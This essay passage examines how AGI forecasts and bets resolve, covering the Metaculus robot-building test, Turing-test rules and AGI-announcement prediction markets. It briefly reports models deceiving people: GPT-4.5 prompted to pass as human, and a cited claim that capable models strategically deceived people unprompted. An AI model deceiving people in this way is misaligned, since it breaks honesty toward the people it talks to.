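Fifteen months later, *BrickCraft-Duo* (2026) reported far better results with toy bricks, which are easier to assemble because they are uniform and snap together. A person placed the first brick, and two arms planned and built the rest of the structure. The arms had no manual to interpret, which also made the task easier. They succeeded in five of five attempts at a snake and four of five at a toy gun. For three harder structures, the researchers collected human corrections for the skills that had failed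 and retrained those skills. The arms then succeeded in four, four and three of five attempts. In total, they succeeded in 20 of 25 attempts, 15 of which came after retraining.

Long builds are hard because a robot that completes each step with probability *p* and can't recover from a mistake finishes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
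| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | close to 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

A robot that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better than this, which is why keeping track of a build matters so much. Barnett also asks for only one demonstration. If attempts were independent, a team whose robot had a 5 percent chance of finishing the kit would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one success in 14 attempts. A robot could therefore pass the Ferrari test years before anyone would trust one to do the job routinely.

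AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* describes a comparable task from surveys of AI researchers, which is to assemble any LEGO set from its pieces and instructions with non-specialised robot hardware. This is stricter in one respect, because training a robot on a single kit wouldn't be enough to pass. Barnett accepts a demonstration that is "sufficiently similar" to the Ferrari, and he doesn't exclude training on the Ferrari itself.

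### Does AGI need hands?

80,000 Hours criticises the definition as both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind other AI, so the robot test could delay resolution until well after a system can do remote jobs or help with scientific research. The definition is too lax because it doesn't test whether a system can pursue a goal over a long period or have new scientific insights. A system could pass every test on the list and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

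The delay matters most to people who read the date as a forecast about office work. Suppose that one system passes the conversation, exam and coding tests in 2027, but the question doesn't resolve until a later version builds the Ferrari in 2032. A university that had used the median to plan its law degrees would be five years late. A company planning for robot labour could expect it too early, because one finished model car is weak evidence of when robots will be common. Denain and Rivière (2026) emphasise in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that software can be copied, but somebody has to manufacture every robot.

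The same report contains the best defense of the robot test, which is that billions of people do physical work. If AGI means human-level ability across most kinds of task, it would be odd to call a machine AGI when it can draft a contract but can't change a bandage or wire a socket. Dropping the robot test would also produce a date that doesn't account for a large share of the world's jobs.

Much of the disagreement is about whether "general intelligence" means the ability to think or the ability to do a job. Someone who loses the use of their hands is no less intelligent, so a system that can't build a model car may still have general intelligence, even though it can't replace a mechanic. Barnett tries to separate the two with the phrase "appropriate actuators," meaning that the system is given a suitable body and tested on whether it can use it.

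The test only partly separates an AI's ability from the quality of its hardware. If the best available robot hands are too clumsy for a small screw, even a brilliant system will fail. If engineers build special clamps for this one kit and load 3D scans of every part, a fairly crude program might succeed, and it would have to be ruled out under the "unified" condition. An AI that talked a beginner through the whole build would show much of the understanding that Barnett wants, but it would fail because it had not assembled the car itself.

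*Barnettian AGI* raises a different objection, which applies to both the exams and the robot test. It argues that a definition of general intelligence has to include the vast majority of humans, and that almost none of the proposed tests do. That seems right about the requirement to average 90 percent across 57 academic subjects. But a forecaster may not need to capture the minimum that counts as general intelligence, since most people want to know when machines will start to change their lives.

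Hendrycks, who led the work on both MMLU and APPS, has since helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, whose ten areas are all cognitive. GPT-4 scores 27 percent by that definition and GPT-5 scores 58, according to Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released*, so a leading model of 2025 was far from AGI even without a robotics test. A definition without such a test can also produce a later forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, which reused criteria close to Barnett's in a 2022 tournament, now asks its expert panel about non-physical work alone. Its median expert doesn't expect AGI until 2050, assuming it arrives this century, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute sets a far higher bar for office work than Barnett's exams do, and it asks different people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the robotics test.

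### What the medians respond to

In 2020 the median was about 50 years away. More recent readings have moved in both directions.

| Source and date | Community median | Middle half of the probability | Distance away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 5 years |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | 7 years |
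| Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | 7½ years |
| Longterm Wiki, 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | | 6½ years |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | | 6 years |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 4 years |

Between February and October 2025, the median forecast moved more than three years later, although language models kept improving. The robot test may explain the delay, since better language models don't necessarily make robots better at assembling a model car. The number of forecasters also grew from 1,499 in February to 1,741 in August, and the newcomers may have been more cautious than existing forecasters.

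From July to October 2026 the median moved sharply in the other direction, coming almost two years closer, and this is harder to explain by progress in robotics. *BrickCraft-Duo* and *JARVIS* appeared in that period, but neither reported results that would justify such a jump. Astra's release did change people's expectations of general models, and it is reasonable to think that better general models will speed up robotics, because they can write control software and plan experiments. Many forecasters may also be entering their date for AGI in some broader sense and paying little attention to the requirement to assemble a model Ferrari.

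Metaculus lets users list and vote on "key factors" that could shift a forecast, and these give some evidence for that second explanation. Eight of the ten factors are visible on the copy from March 2026. They include funding for AI companies, limits on the power grid and chip exports, regulation, and a war between China and Taiwan, which had the most votes at 84. None of the eight mentions robots, which is strange for a question that could well depend on whether a machine can assemble a model car, though the people who vote on factors may not be typical of those who forecast.

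The gap between the medians for Barnett's question and Anthony's should roughly reflect how much time Barnett's harder tests add. That gap was 68 months in October 2025, 50 months in July 2026 and 38 months in October 2026. If forecasters take the robotics test into account, they have cut its expected delay by nearly half in a year, although published robot results improved much less. If they don't, the shrinking gap may only mean that both crowds became more excited about AI in general. Traders on Manifold's copy of the question had an expected date in 2036, but that is an average, which a few very late dates can pull well beyond the median.

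Traders on another Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, bet on whether even Barnett's criteria are too easy. The price implied a 76 percent chance that they are, though only seven people had traded. Once the Metaculus question resolves, the market's creator will examine the system that met the criteria and resolve No if it seems general enough to call AGI, or Yes if calling it that would be absurd. In an unclear case, the creator may cancel the market or pay out in proportion to the views of a few AI safety researchers. The suggested test is whether the system could run a company, develop medicines, go to the moon or fight a war with only more computing power and resources, or whether fundamental limitations would stop it.

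The market has only seven traders, who bet play money, so it is weak evidence. It also covers only whether the Metaculus question is too weak, not whether it is too strict. If a system is running companies and developing medicines in 2029 but nobody has had it build a model car, the Metaculus question could stay open for lack of a demonstration, and the market would then stay open too.

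## Turing tests as settlement rules

Both Metaculus bundles include a conversation test, and some bets and markets on AGI use nothing else. These tests descend from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game. In the usual modern version, a judge types messages to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing didn't fix how long the conversation should last, who should judge or how often the judges have to be wrong, so anyone settling a bet this way has to specify those details.

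The pass mark most often attributed to Turing, fooling 30 percent of judges, comes from a forecast. He predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular people, separates that forecast from his criterion, which was whether the machine would fool judges as often as a man pretending to be a woman does. A 2008 contest nevertheless used the forecast as its pass mark. TechNewsWorld reported that programs had to convince 30 percent of the judges, and that the best, Elbot, convinced a quarter.

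### The Loebner silver medal

Anthony's question about "weakly general" AI asks for a test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize. The prize was part of an annual chatbot contest that Hugh Loebner, an American business owner, created around 1990. He offered $25,000 and a silver medal for a program that could fool half the judges in text, and $100,000 and a gold medal for one that could also look and sound like a person (International Herald Tribune, 2001). No program won either prize.

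According to the Loebner Prize (2005) announcement of the 2006 contest, each of four judges would spend 27 minutes at a time with a program on one terminal and a person on another. The judge would then divide 100 points between the two according to how human they seemed, without declaring a tie. Every program would face all four judges, each time alongside a different person, and would win the silver medal if it got more points than the person at least twice.

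The Loebner Prize rules changed over the years. Conversations lasted five minutes in 2008 and 25 minutes in 2018, and the last contest, in 2019, had no judges, so "Loebner silver" can mean very different tests depending on the year. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) was about the medal itself. It opened two years after the final contest and resolved Ambiguous. Anthony's question avoided that outcome because he requires only an equivalent test.

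Luck also matters when there are only four verdicts. A judge facing a flawless imitator could do no better than guess, so the machine would win each pairing half the time. Its chance of winning at least two of four, and so the medal, is 11/16, or about 69 percent. A mediocre program that wins 30 percent of its pairings would still have a 35 percent chance. Anthony asks for a system that passes "reliably", which presumably means in more than one contest, but he gives no number.

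### Barnett's test and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Barnett replaced his car-building question with Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). In a long test, the AI talks with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. In an informed test, all judges and human participants have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. In an adversarial test, the judges try to expose the machine and the human participants try to prove that they are human. The machine passes if at least 50 percent of judges rate it more human than at least 20 percent of the human participants. The question resolves when somebody publishes a credible document reporting such a test, provided Metaculus administrators think the test was well designed.

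The third set of rules comes from a bet between Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kurzweil bet that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029, and Kapor bet against it. The Long Now Foundation administers the wager on its Long Bets site. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

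Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), a committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, chooses three judges and three "human foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge exchanges text messages for two hours with each of the four candidates (the three foils and the computer), for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. All the candidates may invent life stories. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human or machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

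The computer passes if at least two of the three judges call it human and its median rank equals or exceeds the median ranks of at least two of the three foils. A full session has at least three trials, but Kurzweil doesn't specify whether the computer must pass one, most or all of them.

| | Loebner silver, 2006 | Barnett | Kurzweil–Kapor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 4 | Any number, all AI experts | 3, chosen by the committee |
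| Human participants | 4 | Any number, all AI experts | 3, unknown to the judges |
| Conversation | 27 minutes per pair, text | At least 2 hours, any medium that allows language | 2 hours per candidate, text |
| Votes needed | Beats a person in 2 of 4 pairings | Half the judges rate it above 20% of the humans | 2 of 3 judges call it human, and its median rank matches or beats those of 2 of 3 humans |

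Barnett requires the AI to communicate "with judges" for two hours, but doesn't say that each judge gets two hours. If ten judges shared one session, each would have twelve minutes, though an administrator could reject such a test as badly designed.

### The same votes under different rules

Suppose the Kurzweil–Kapor committee happens to choose only AI experts, so that its trial also meets Barnett's conditions, and the judges return these invented ranks:

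| | Machine | Human A | Human B | Human C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Median | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Judges 1 and 2 rated the machine above Human C. Two of three judges is more than half, and one of three humans is more than 20 percent, so the machine passes Barnett's test. If the same two judges also called it human, it would meet one of the bet's conditions. But its median rank of 2 beats only Human C's, and the bet requires it to match or beat two of the humans. It therefore fails, and Kapor wins if no later computer passes.

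Any machine that meets the bet's ranking condition also gets enough votes to pass Barnett's test. A machine with a median rank of 1 was ranked last by at least two of the three judges, so every human has a higher median and the machine fails the condition. A machine that meets it must therefore have a median of at least 2, which means that at least two judges ranked it above at least one human. Barnett's test is harder in another respect, because the bet doesn't require anyone involved to know much about AI.

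Small changes in the required fractions can also change the result. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, defined AGI by a similar test but required half the judges to rate the machine above a third of the human participants. Suppose there are ten judges and five human participants, and six judges rate the machine above exactly one person while four rate it last. The machine passes Barnett's rule, since one person in five is 20 percent, but fails Samotsvety's.

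Barnett's threshold is lenient toward a good imitator, which would pass even if five of the ten judges correctly picked it as the least human participant. Judges who were only guessing would each pick it one time in six, so fewer than two of the ten would do so on average. A flawless imitator would therefore almost never fail, whereas under the 2006 Loebner rules it would fail nearly a third of the time.

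### Manifold's AGI clock

The clock on Manifold's AI page is based on its market *AGI When?*, which resolves to the year in which an AI system exists that is "capable of passing a high quality, adversarial Turing test". The market's description refers traders to Barnett's question or the Kurzweil–Kapor bet for criteria and notes that the criteria are still a draft. The machine in the table above would pass one of those tests and fail the other, and the description doesn't specify which takes precedence.

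The word "capable" creates another difficulty, because a machine can be capable of passing a test that nobody has run. One trader asked who was organising the tests, and how anyone could know that existing AI wouldn't already pass. Another replied that no tests seemed to be planned. If nobody runs one, whoever resolves the market may have to judge how a machine would have done.

### What GPT-4.5 passed

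When people say AI has passed the Turing test, they are usually referring to an experiment first released in 2025. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had each interrogator hold two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and choose after five minutes which was human. A machine's pass rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human, so 50 percent means interrogators did no better than chance.

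GPT-4.5 had a pass rate of 73 percent when prompted to play a character. Llama 3.1, with the same prompt, reached 56 percent, which was not significantly different from chance. The two comparison systems were GPT-4o, which reached 21 percent, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which reached 23 percent. In the version published in May 2026, three systems reached at least 50 percent.

GPT-4.5's pass rate depended heavily on the character it was told to play. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* quotes the prompt, which told the model to type in lowercase, misspell words, answer in a word or two and not try very hard to convince anyone. Without that prompt, the pass rate fell to 36 percent.

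The strongest support for Mollick's decision to count the conversation test as met is that the 73 percent rate is well above the half that a Loebner silver required, and that the five-minute length matches the 2008 contest. But five minutes is much shorter than the 25 or 27 minutes used in other years, and shorter still than Barnett's two hours with experts. The experiment also cannot decide the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. The creator of *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* told Manifold's traders that only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation can do that. Kurzweil expected a long run of dubious claims that a machine had passed. When people announced in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had done so, he posted a transcript to show its weaknesses.

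Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. A Manifold trader who had tried the experiment's online version criticized them, since a coin flip would have picked it only half the time. That is a little unfair, because the participants were trying to use evidence. They probably took sloppy typing and short answers as signs of a person, and the researchers had told the model to produce both. Judges who knew about the prompt could ignore those signs or even count them against a candidate, so the 73 percent is weak evidence about how GPT-4.5 would do against informed judges.

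No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined two-hour conversations with expert judges. Other recent studies test something else:

- *Human or Machine?* (2026) used spoken dialogue, which people classified correctly 73 percent of the time. Nine AI models that acted as judges averaged 45 percent.
- Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests on 37 AI agents, but conversation was only one of six tasks. The others included captioning images and estimating colours.
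- *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) proposes a test that mixes several people with several AIs, partly because the classical format is difficult to standardise.

### Is conversation the hardest of Anthony's four tests?

Metaculus administrators have narrowed what counts as a conversation test for Anthony's question. They found transcripts from past Loebner contests in which judges put Winograd schemas to the chatbots, and concluded that the criterion means an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, which excludes people with little or no knowledge of the field. The administrators set no minimum length, but on this reading Jones and Bergen's result probably doesn't count, so the conversation test probably remains open, as does *Montezuma's Revenge*.

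The judges listed in the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) included a professor of AI and robotics, a specialist in knowledge representation and the chief technology correspondent of *New Scientist*. No program fooled any of these judges. The programs of the time were so weak, however, that expertise was hardly necessary. A second panel, made up of schoolboys who had only ten minutes per round, also identified the machine every time.

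*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a LessWrong post written soon after GPT-4 came out, argues that this Turing test is the hardest of Anthony's four tests because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who notices a weakness can spend the rest of the conversation on it, whereas exam questions are fixed. In the 2018 finals, a program faced four judges for 25 minutes each. According to the post, even an unpractised judge could usually spot a bot within two minutes.

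That last claim now looks wrong, since GPT-4.5 beat ordinary interrogators who had five minutes. The author was right, though, to doubt the forecast of the time, which gave a 25 percent chance that a system would meet all of Anthony's criteria by July 2024. The argument about weaknesses still holds, because Jones and Bergen's participants had little time to find one and no particular training in where to look. It is difficult to say whether conversation is harder than the Atari game, but it takes more people to test. An enthusiast can have a model play a game at home, while an adversarial test needs several knowledgeable judges and several people willing to compete against the machine.

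### Refusals and suspicious knowledge

A judge may not need any skill to identify a commercial chatbot. A commenter on one of the Metaculus questions pointed out that a mainstream model, if asked how to make chemical weapons, will respond with a stiff statement of its principles. The same question could expose far more capable systems, so a machine that did most people's jobs might still fail the Turing test because its developer requires it to refuse such requests.

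Asking about chemical weapons is a poor way to tell a model from a person, because most people couldn't answer either. They would say "no idea" or ask why the judge wanted to know, and a model can do the same without breaking any policy. A lecture about safety would reveal the model, but a prompt like GPT-4.5's can prevent that. A better test would be to ask for something that a person can do in seconds and that many developers train their models to avoid, such as a cruel joke about a named politician. Barnett's human participants know how models fail, so they could offer such a joke before anyone asked.

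Barnett's criteria don't prevent a developer from lifting the restrictions for the test. Researchers could also retrain a downloadable model such as Llama. But someone would have to do this and then organise the test, because Barnett's question requires a published result even if a machine could obviously pass. The objection is weaker for Manifold's market, where a resolver could treat a refusal as the company's choice and still judge the system capable.

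Too much knowledge can expose a machine as well. Steve Worswick, who created Mitsuku, which won the bronze medal in 2018, gave the example of asking for the population of Norway. An exact answer is correct but not very human, while "no idea" is human but neither intelligent nor useful. According to the LessWrong post, a developer could fix this fairly easily with extra training or a better prompt. Jones and Bergen's results support this claim for short conversations, since a prompt that made GPT-4.5 seem less able doubled its pass rate.

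The same persona would be less likely to work in a two-hour conversation with experts. Someone who gives three-word answers and makes no effort seems natural in a quick chat among strangers. In Barnett's test, though, the human participants are trying to prove that they are human, and a candidate who made no effort would look odd beside them. The machine would also have to remember what it had pretended not to know.

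Traders on Manifold's market have argued over whether Kapor could fairly win if a machine failed the test because it was too clever to seem human. One trader thought he could. Kapor based his own case on the difficulty of precise imitation, and Turing knew that his test demanded more of a machine than intelligence. On this view, Turing accepted that bias so that nobody could doubt a machine that passed.

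That defence makes the test useful for proving that an AI has an ability but unreliable for dating when it gained it. Samotsvety's forecasters conceded this about their own definition, since judges might still identify an AI long after its capabilities and economic value had become very high. On *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, another Manifold market, one trader claimed that everyone at least agreed a machine must pass the long test to be AGI. Another disagreed, and suspected that many people would fail it too if the examiners seriously thought they might be machines. Jones and Bergen's experiment lends this some support, because judges took GPT-4.5 rather than the real person for the human in nearly three games out of four.

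### Who will hold the test?

Forecasters have been more confident about the bet than about Barnett's test, although the bet has stricter voting requirements. In October 2025 the median for Barnett's question was 10 May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds by the end of that year. At the same time, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a Metaculus question on the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, had a forecast of 85 percent. The bet's judges need not be AI experts. Kurzweil's rules also provide for a final session in 2029, whereas nobody has committed to holding Barnett's test.

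Manifold's traders were much less sure, and gave the same bet 52 percent in November 2025, according to the related markets listed on *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Part of the difference may be doubt that anyone will enter a suitable machine. One trader on the *AGI When?* market argued that no company will ever train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules. The trader may be right about what companies will want to do in public, but the argument is too strong as a claim about ability. GPT-4.5 needed only a prompt to pose as a person, and *RogueAI* (2026) cites research in which capable models strategically deceived people without being told to.

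The same trader suggested that the bet could end without a test. Kurzweil might concede because no company will build a machine dishonest enough to pass, or Kapor might concede because he thinks the machines are clever enough to pass, even if their training keeps them honest. Kapor's concession would settle the $20,000 bet, but *AGI When?* depends on whether a capable machine exists, so its traders would then have to argue over how much weight to give his opinion.

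## Markets that pay out when a company says it has AGI

An announcement contract pays out if a company says it has achieved AGI, whether or not it has, so nobody needs to organise a two-hour Turing test to resolve it. Polymarket and Kalshi both list such contracts. In September 2026, OpenAI's president told reporters that he thought AGI had arrived, which gave traders a real case to argue about.

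### Three contracts

Polymarket's "OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?" pays if OpenAI or "an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created an AGI. The market resolves primarily on official information from OpenAI or its representatives, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), a page on a site that grades the wording of prediction markets, gives the contract a C. The contract accepts several sources and has no rule for conflicts between them.

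Kalshi has two contracts, and the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare displays the rules of both. The rule Solflare displays for *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* is a single sentence, and the contract pays if OpenAI announces that "they have attained AGI" by the deadline. Kalshi verifies the outcome "from OpenAI" and lists no other source.

Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* requires a company to announce "officially" and explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Statements about "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" or "toward AGI" systems don't count. Any publicly traded company qualifies, as does any private company covered by at least two of the major news sources on Kalshi's list.

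| | Polymarket, OpenAI | Kalshi, OpenAI | Kalshi, any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to speak | OpenAI or an official representative | OpenAI | Any verifiable company, officially |
| What they have to announce | That OpenAI has created an AGI | That OpenAI has attained AGI | Explicitly, that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI |
| Evidence | Official information and a consensus of credible reporting | OpenAI | 21 sources, including news organisations, regulatory filings and the company |
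| Who decides | Holders of a cryptocurrency, if anyone disputes the result | Kalshi staff | Kalshi staff |

None of the three defines AGI or requires the announcement to be true. The resolver therefore doesn't have to settle arguments about robots, exams or judges, but still has to decide what counts as an announcement. Only the any-company contract says much about what an announcement has to contain. Under its rules, a company's claim to have "reached AGI" would trigger a payout, but a claim to have "an AGI-level system" would not, even if both described the same machine.

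The any-company contract is also easy to satisfy deliberately. A start-up with a little press coverage could do it by issuing a press release that calls an ordinary chatbot AGI. Kalshi sensibly bars anyone with material non-public information from trading on the contract, because a person who has read the script for a product launch knows whether the company is about to claim AGI.

The speaker has even more control over the outcome than the insiders. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column about prediction markets, describes a market on which words would come up in an earnings call by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by reading out the words people had bet on. About $50,000 was at stake, and he later described his remarks as trolling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could settle Polymarket's AGI contract just as easily.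 Manipulation for profit is unlikely, because he has much bigger reasons to use or avoid the word than the $78,000 that had changed hands on that contract by June 2026. The larger problem is that traders have to forecast a public relations decision.

### Who decides what counts as an announcement

At Kalshi, a staff member decides how a market resolves by comparing events with its rules. This is quick, but it can put a rule's literal wording ahead of the facts. One Kalshi market on the size of the Oscars audience was to resolve when a major news source published the viewing figures. According to Astral Codex Ten, the *New York Times* published a number within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept the first number, and traders who had bet on the correct one lost. The same could happen if a newspaper reported that a company had declared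 AGI and then corrected the story.

On Polymarket, an approved user proposes a result, which stands if nobody disputes it. Disputed cases go to a vote among people who own a cryptocurrency called UMA and have staked some of it. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so the system rewards voting with the majority. A voter who believes that an executive's remark was an announcement, but expects 70 percent of the votes to go to No, has a financial incentive to vote No.

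UMA's voting system works as long as voters expect one another to choose the correct answer, which is usually the easiest one for strangers to agree on. UMA token holders also benefit from honest results, since their tokens would lose value if people stopped trusting the votes. But the system can fail badly when few people are paying attention. In a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States, some holders of Yes waited until Polymarket's employees were out of the office, then flooded the voters with requests to resolve Yes. An employee recommended No with two minutes left, too late for voters to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to match the vote, which finished at 99 percent Yes.

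Astral Codex Ten calls that case the only real breakdown among its examples and describes the others as honest disputes over ambiguous rules. It adds that Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi closer to five thousand, so a handful of bad results is not surprising. That is a fair defence of the platforms in general, but it is less reassuring for AGI contracts, because most markets depend on a score or an election result, while an AGI announcement is likely to be ambiguous.

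Two of the disputes closely resemble a possible AGI dispute. One was about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who had vowed to avoid suits until the war ended, would wear one. He appeared in a jacket that might have been a suit, but most news organisations declined to call it one, so voters chose No. Over the following months he wore similar clothes, and the press began to call them suits. Voters then had to choose between their earlier ruling and the new consensus, and they switched sides several times before settling on No. Polymarket's voters could face the same choice if journalists gradually start to write that OpenAI "has" AGI without any new statement from the company.

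The other dispute followed Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. *When prediction markets fail*, published by Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, a16z crypto, explains that traders could not tell whether the market should follow "official information" or a "consensus of credible reporting". Polymarket's AGI contract relies on the same two sources and puts official information first, but it doesn't specify whether strong reporting can make up for the lack of an official statement.

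Relying on one source has its own risks. a16z crypto also describes a contract on the end of a US government shutdown that depended on a federal agency's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update its site until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. Kalshi's OpenAI contract similarly depends on OpenAI, which is now also Kalshi's business partner. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*, reported that their July 2026 deal was OpenAI's first with a regulated betting exchange. There is no sign that the deal has influenced any ruling, but Kalshi's staff would have to interpret the words of a partner whose product advertises Kalshi's odds.

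### What the price measures

People who want to know when AGI will arrive sometimes look at these prices for clues. In late 2025, The Information did so in an article on AI betting, at a time when Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of an OpenAI announcement in 2026 at 11 to 15 percent. But an announcement can happen with or without AGI. Write A for an announcement before the deadline and R for real AGI by then, under whatever definition a trader prefers. The chance of an announcement is

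P(A) = P(R) × P(A | R) + (1 − P(R)) × P(A | not R).

The price of such a market reflects both the chance that the company builds AGI and says so and the chance that it makes the claim without having built it. Two traders can therefore disagree about how likely the company is to build AGI and still agree on the price.

| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of real AGI by the deadline | 4% | 20% |
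| Chance of an announcement if AGI is real | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of an announcement if it isn't | 10% | 2% |
| Announcement of real AGI | 2% | 10% |
| Announcement without real AGI | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Fair price | 11.6% | 11.6% |

A sceptic and a believer might both pay about 12 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a company says it has AGI. If the company did say so, the sceptic would think there was a 17 percent chance that it was true, and the believer would think 86 percent. Someone who saw only the price couldn't tell which of them had set it.

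The sceptic's price is also more sensitive to OpenAI's willingness to claim AGI than to the chance of real AGI. If she raises her chance of real AGI from 4 to 8 percent, her price rises from 11.6 to 13.2. If she instead keeps that chance at 4 percent but raises the chance of an empty announcement from 10 to 15 percent, because she thinks OpenAI has become somewhat keener to use the term, her price rises to 16.4.

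Kalshi prices suggest that a good deal of the probability of an AGI announcement comes from companies claiming AGI without having it. The probability of such a claim is at least the probability of any announcement minus the probability of AGI by the same date. On 8 June 2026, the price of the any-company contract implied a 73 percent chance of an announcement before 2031. The following month, Metaculus forecasters had a median of October 2032 for Barnett's "first general AI system", so they gave it less than a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2031. Together, these figures imply that at least 23 of the 73 points come from companies claiming AGI before a system meets Barnett's criteria. This estimate is rough, because the two groups of forecasters are different and Barnett's question may resolve late if no one has a system build the model Ferrari. Still, it would be surprising if no company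 claimed AGI early.

In a copy of Kalshi's OpenAI contract from 3 April 2026, traders gave a 15 percent chance of an AGI announcement before 2027, 26 percent before 2028 and 44 percent before 2030. These prices implied a chance of about 13 percent in each year from 2027 to 2029, provided there had been no announcement before that year. If traders had been forecasting a technology that gets closer every year, the yearly chance should probably have risen. A flat rate makes more sense for a decision that executives could take at any time.

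It could also be careless pricing. The any-company contract was priced at 64 percent for before 2029, 71 percent for before 2030 and 73 percent for before 2031. These prices imply that, if no company had announced AGI before the year began, the chance of an announcement would be 19 percent in 2029 but only 7 percent in 2030. There is no obvious reason for such a drop, and the most likely explanation is that few people trade the later dates.

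### Thirteen percent and five percent

According to third-party copies of the two OpenAI contracts, on 17 June 2026 Polymarket's price implied a 13 percent chance of an announcement by the end of the year, and Kalshi's implied a 5 percent chance.

A gap like that usually attracts traders who want a safe profit. One of them could buy Yes on Kalshi for 5 cents and No on Polymarket for 87 cents. If both contracts resolved the same way, she would collect $1 after spending 92 cents, a return of almost 9 percent in six and a half months before fees. Her purchases would also push the two prices closer together.

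Thin trading is one reason this may not have happened. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), which tracks the Polymarket contract, recorded $10 of trading in 24 hours in May and about $9,100 of open offers to buy or sell, and warned that small orders could move the price. By 11 June, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, the contract had attracted 504 traders and 3,371 transactions, which works out at about $23 each. By comparison, a Polymarket contract on how often Elon Musk would tweet in one week drew $686,000, and The Information reported bets of nearly $10 million on the release of a single OpenAI model.

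A trader who put $1,000 into the two-sided bet would make about $87, and with so little money on offer, she might struggle to find sellers even for that amount. She would also need accounts on both platforms, and Polymarket has historically operated outside the United States. The gap could survive because closing it wasn't worth anyone's time.

Kalshi's price was 15 percent in early April, close to Polymarket's. By mid-June it had fallen by two-thirds, while Polymarket's had stayed between 12 and 14 percent since mid-May. A single determined seller on Kalshi might be enough to explain the difference.

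The contracts' wording may also explain the price gap, because the two-sided bet is safe only if both contracts resolve the same way. If Polymarket pays and Kalshi doesn't, the trader loses all 92 cents. If Kalshi pays and Polymarket doesn't, she collects $2. If the prices are accurate, the 8-point gap equals the chance that only Polymarket pays minus the chance that only Kalshi pays.

A figure of that size could be right. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance of a formal declaration, which both platforms would accept, and a 30 percent chance that an executive says only something vaguer. If Polymarket's voters would accept the vaguer remark 30 percent of the time, Polymarket's contract is worth 4 + 9 = 13 cents. If Kalshi's staff would accept it only 3 percent of the time, Kalshi's contract is worth about 5 cents. With these invented numbers, traders who agreed about OpenAI's behaviour could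 still produce both prices. a16z crypto argues more generally that when people distrust a market's resolver, the market's prices reflect both the chance of the event and guesses about the ruling.

With so few trades, the gap is weak evidence for either explanation. But eleven weeks later an OpenAI executive made such a remark.

### Brockman's remarks

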